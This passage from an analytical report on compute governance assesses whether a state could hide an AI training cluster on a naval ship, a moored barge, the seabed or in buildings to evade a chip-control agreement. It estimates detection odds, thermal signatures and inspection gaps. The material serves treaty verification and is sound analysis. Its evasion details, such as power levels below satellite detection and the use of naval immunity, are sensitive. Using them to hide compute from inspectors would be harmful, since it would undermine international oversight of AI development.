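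A naval auxiliary needs less of a cover story because navies seldom explain what their ships do. Its immunity from boarding would protect it even after searchers became suspicious. The clearest sign would be large engines running for months at anchor, when a naval ship normally needs a few megawatts. A nuclear vessel would not show that sign, though its reactor would still warm the water at the berth. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so a navy might be able to power a cluster covertly.

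The most likely event to expose either kind of ship is a disclosure by someone who converted it, supplied it or served aboard.

### A barge in its owner's port

A barge moored in its owner's port is easy to photograph but hard to tell apart from the pontoons, floating docks and work barges that may surround it, some of them with roofs. The barge may have no permanent number, because the IMO numbering scheme leaves out craft without engines. It could also draw power from land and so have no hot funnels.

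A roofed barge can hide a whole ship from imaging overhead. The Hughes Mining Barge, which the CIA developed for the submarine project, later held the *Sea Shadow*, an experimental US Navy ship, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Sea Shadow, Hughes Mining Barge Available for Display*.

Sheltered water makes the heat easier to see. If a barge draws its power from land, all the heat comes from the cluster and its cooling. In a current of 0.05 metres per second, with the warm water mixed to a depth of 5 metres, a 100-metre Landsat pixel would warm by about 0.1°C at 10 megawatts, 0.5°C at 50 and 1.5°C at 150. Natural variation is roughly 0.3 to 0.5°C. Landsat would pass over about 23 times in six months, and perhaps seven of those images would be clear. So a 150-megawatt barge should show up, a 50-megawatt barge is borderline and a 10-megawatt barge would be invisible. But harbours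 often contain other sources of warm water, such as power stations and factories.

If a barge were moored in its owner state's port, foreign aircraft and patrol boats would have to stay outside territorial waters. The state also controls the port records, the electricity records and access to the quay. Searchers would detect the barge in the first clear image, but the search would stall because they could not tell that it carried an AI cluster.

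Installing the power supply is the step most likely to expose the two larger barges. Supplying 50 megawatts or more usually requires a new substation and heavy cables, and satellite images can show that work on the quay. A barge with its own generators would need exhausts and fuel. A 10-megawatt barge might be able to use an existing port connection, so a dockworker or a missing batch of chips would be more likely to expose it.

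### The chance that searchers single out each vessel

The ranges in the table are judgements of the chance that, within six months, searchers will have enough reason to request an inspection of that particular vessel. All rows except the first assume that the parties to an agreement are actively looking and can buy sharp images of suspect vessels.

| Case | 10 MW | 50 MW | 150 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
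| Silent ship, routine monitoring only | 5–15% | 5–20% | 5–20% |
| Silent ship, regular ocean sweeps | 50–90% | 65–95% | 70–95% |
| Visible merchant ship | 10–30% | 30–60% | 50–80% |
| Naval auxiliary | 5–20% | 20–50% | 40–70% |
| Barge in its owner's port | 5–20% | 20–50% | 50–80% |

The silent ship's behaviour gives it away, so its power use adds little to the chance of identifying it. Power use matters much more for the others because it is the only thing about them that looks wrong. The figures for the naval auxiliary and the barge are the least certain because they depend on what intelligence agencies know from human sources, which outsiders cannot estimate well.

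Proving what a suspected ship carries is harder. Without an inspection, the chance of confirming a suspicion might be 10 to 30%, mostly through a witness or leaked records. If inspectors could board promptly, it might be 80 to 95%. Even with regular sweeps, the chance of singling out a silent 50-megawatt ship and then proving what it carries would therefore be only about 7 to 29% without a right to board, and 52 to 90% with one.

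### Data centres on the seabed

A government trying to hide a cluster at sea could also put it underwater. In September 2026, Teague and colleagues examined this option for a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents that draws 150 to 200 megawatts. They imagine 75 to 100 sealed 2-megawatt pods, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed and connected to land by a power cable.

Nobody has built anything close to this. Microsoft's Project Natick ran 864 servers in a pod off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, using 240 kilowatts. A Chinese module near Shanghai, which is only partly submerged, was using 2.3 megawatts in May 2026. Natick's servers failed at about an eighth of the rate of servers on land, probably because the pod was filled with dry nitrogen and had no people inside. But Natick had no AI chips, and a failed server stayed off until a ship raised the pod.

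Repairs are therefore the main obstacle, and dry nitrogen doesn't prevent faults in the optical links. A government could install many spare links and chips instead, but Teague and colleagues expect this would still cause severe delays.

Once the cluster was running, it would be hard to notice. At a depth of 35 metres, a current faster than 0.17 metres per second would keep surface warming below natural variation. The surface might warm by 0.7 to 2.4°C, but only in very calm water. The pods' transformers would produce an estimated 127 to 147 decibels under water, compared with about 156 for a single offshore wind turbine. Searchers would probably have to place hydrophones inside the owner's territorial sea to hear them.

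Building a seabed cluster is much easier to detect. It takes the same skill in making pressure hulls as building full-sized submarines, which only about 14 to 17 countries can do. About 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables that the cluster needs. These are commercial ships that carry AIS. Teague and colleagues conclude that a government would find it easier to hide a cluster underground or in an ordinary industrial building, although they want intelligence agencies to watch for seabed sites.

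Only some of these findings apply to a surface ship with a crew.

| Finding about the seabed | Does it apply to a staffed surface ship? |
|---|---|
| Power and cooling are manageable | Yes, though the ship has to make its own power |
| Repairs are the main obstacle | No, because technicians can reach the racks |
| Heat is hard to see from space | Partly. The ship's warm water stays near the surface, and its funnels may be hot |
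| Sound is weak and hard to attribute | Partly. A ship is noisier, and on the high seas anyone may listen nearby |
| Radar and cameras can't see the running cluster | No, they can see the hull |
| Construction depends on a few yards and cable ships | Mostly not. Many yards can convert a ship, and it needs no cable |

A ship avoids the problem that makes the seabed unattractive but gives up the seabed's main advantage, so Teague and colleagues' low estimate of the risk from seabed sites is weak evidence about ships. Their comparison with land is more useful because a building, like a ship, lets technicians reach the racks, and it doesn't need a shipyard.

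### Hiding the same cluster on land

Koopmanschap and Barten concluded in July 2026 that searchers can mostly detect land sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, if the owner isn't trying to hide them. Such a site needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, but it usually has cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious. At about 1 megawatt, the cooling equipment looks like a hotel's or a supermarket's.

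The 10-megawatt figure rests on one small study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so it can't show where in that range detection starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the number comes from a single analysis, and that more effort or secret methods might find smaller sites.

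The figure also doesn't apply to a ship, because radar can detect the hull of a ship carrying a 10-megawatt cluster, but seawater cooling means there are no cooling towers to reveal what is on board.

Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that an owner trying to hide a site could keep a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents undetected, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide. They call this part of their analysis very uncertain. The range covers most of the clusters in the three ship cases, so a government that can hide one of those on a ship might well be able to hide it in a building.

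Other research also suggests that data centres can be hard to identify. The Federation of American Scientists focused on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings without clear outward signs. Epoch AI said in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that some data centres are so obscure that no news report or database mentions them. Scher and Thiergart warn that some detection methods may not distinguish an underground data centre from other construction. A government might also keep extra chips inside a declared data centre, so Baker and colleagues suggest checking for hidden rooms.

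Smuggled chips offer some evidence that AI hardware can be hidden in buildings. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 equals roughly a third of the country's total AI computing power. Most of them are presumably running in buildings, and the public doesn't know which ones. This doesn't show that chips in buildings could stay hidden from a determined search, because intelligence agencies may know more and no inspectors have had access.

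A state could also divide the work among many sites. Rahman (2026) calculates in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that about 100 small sites, linked by ordinary internet connections, could match the computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, though less efficiently.

| | Surface ship | Seabed | Underground | Ordinary industrial building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
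| Exposure while preparing it | Months in a shipyard | Pressure hulls and cable laying | Excavation, which can pass for mining | Ordinary deliveries |
| Exposure while running | Hull always visible; outsiders can approach it on the high seas | Very little | Ventilation and power supply | Cooling equipment and power use |
| Repairs | Crew aboard | Raise the pod or rely on spares | On site | On site |
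| After searchers suspect it | May move or claim immunity | Hard to move | Can't move | Can't move, though the chips can |

### Whether a ship is worth the risk

A ship looks like a poor hiding place compared with a building. Foreign aircraft can approach it on the high seas. Few large ships stay in mid-ocean, while many industrial buildings use 10 megawatts. Converting the ship also creates witnesses. A single storm, fire or limpet mine could destroy every chip on board, and a hundred thousand chips cost about $3 billion.

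One ship might not be enough. In Plan A, a scenario published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree to control AI chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group thinks the parties could locate 98.5% of existing chips. A comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without leaving unambiguous evidence, with a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The group stresses that it is very uncertain about this.

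A state would need five 150-megawatt ships to carry 1.5 million H100-equivalents, using chips from 2028. If each ship had an independent 20% chance of exposure, searchers would have a 67% chance of exposing at least one. One discovery would probably lead them to look for the rest. Dividing a cluster among buildings carries the same risk, but a state has many more buildings than ships to choose from.

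The best argument for using a ship is that most proposals concentrate their inspections on land. If the agreement doesn't cover ships, a government that expects a thorough search of its territory has a reason to move the cluster to sea. A naval auxiliary would then be legally protected and attract little attention, especially if it carried a 10-megawatt cluster.

A ship also leaves less evidence. Investigators who suspect a building can search years of old images for the day the generators arrived, and the building will still be there when inspectors come, but a ship may have left. Its owner might need only a few weeks at sea to break one of the lower training limits, and could then return the chips to a declared site before anyone counted them again.

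This argument is strongest for a state that has a large navy and faces strict inspections on land and an agreement that doesn't cover ships. It is much weaker if the agreement does cover ships or if inspectors count chips often, because the chips at sea would be missing from the count on land. If land inspections are weak, a ship offers little advantage, since the same government could put the racks in a warehouse without needing a shipyard.
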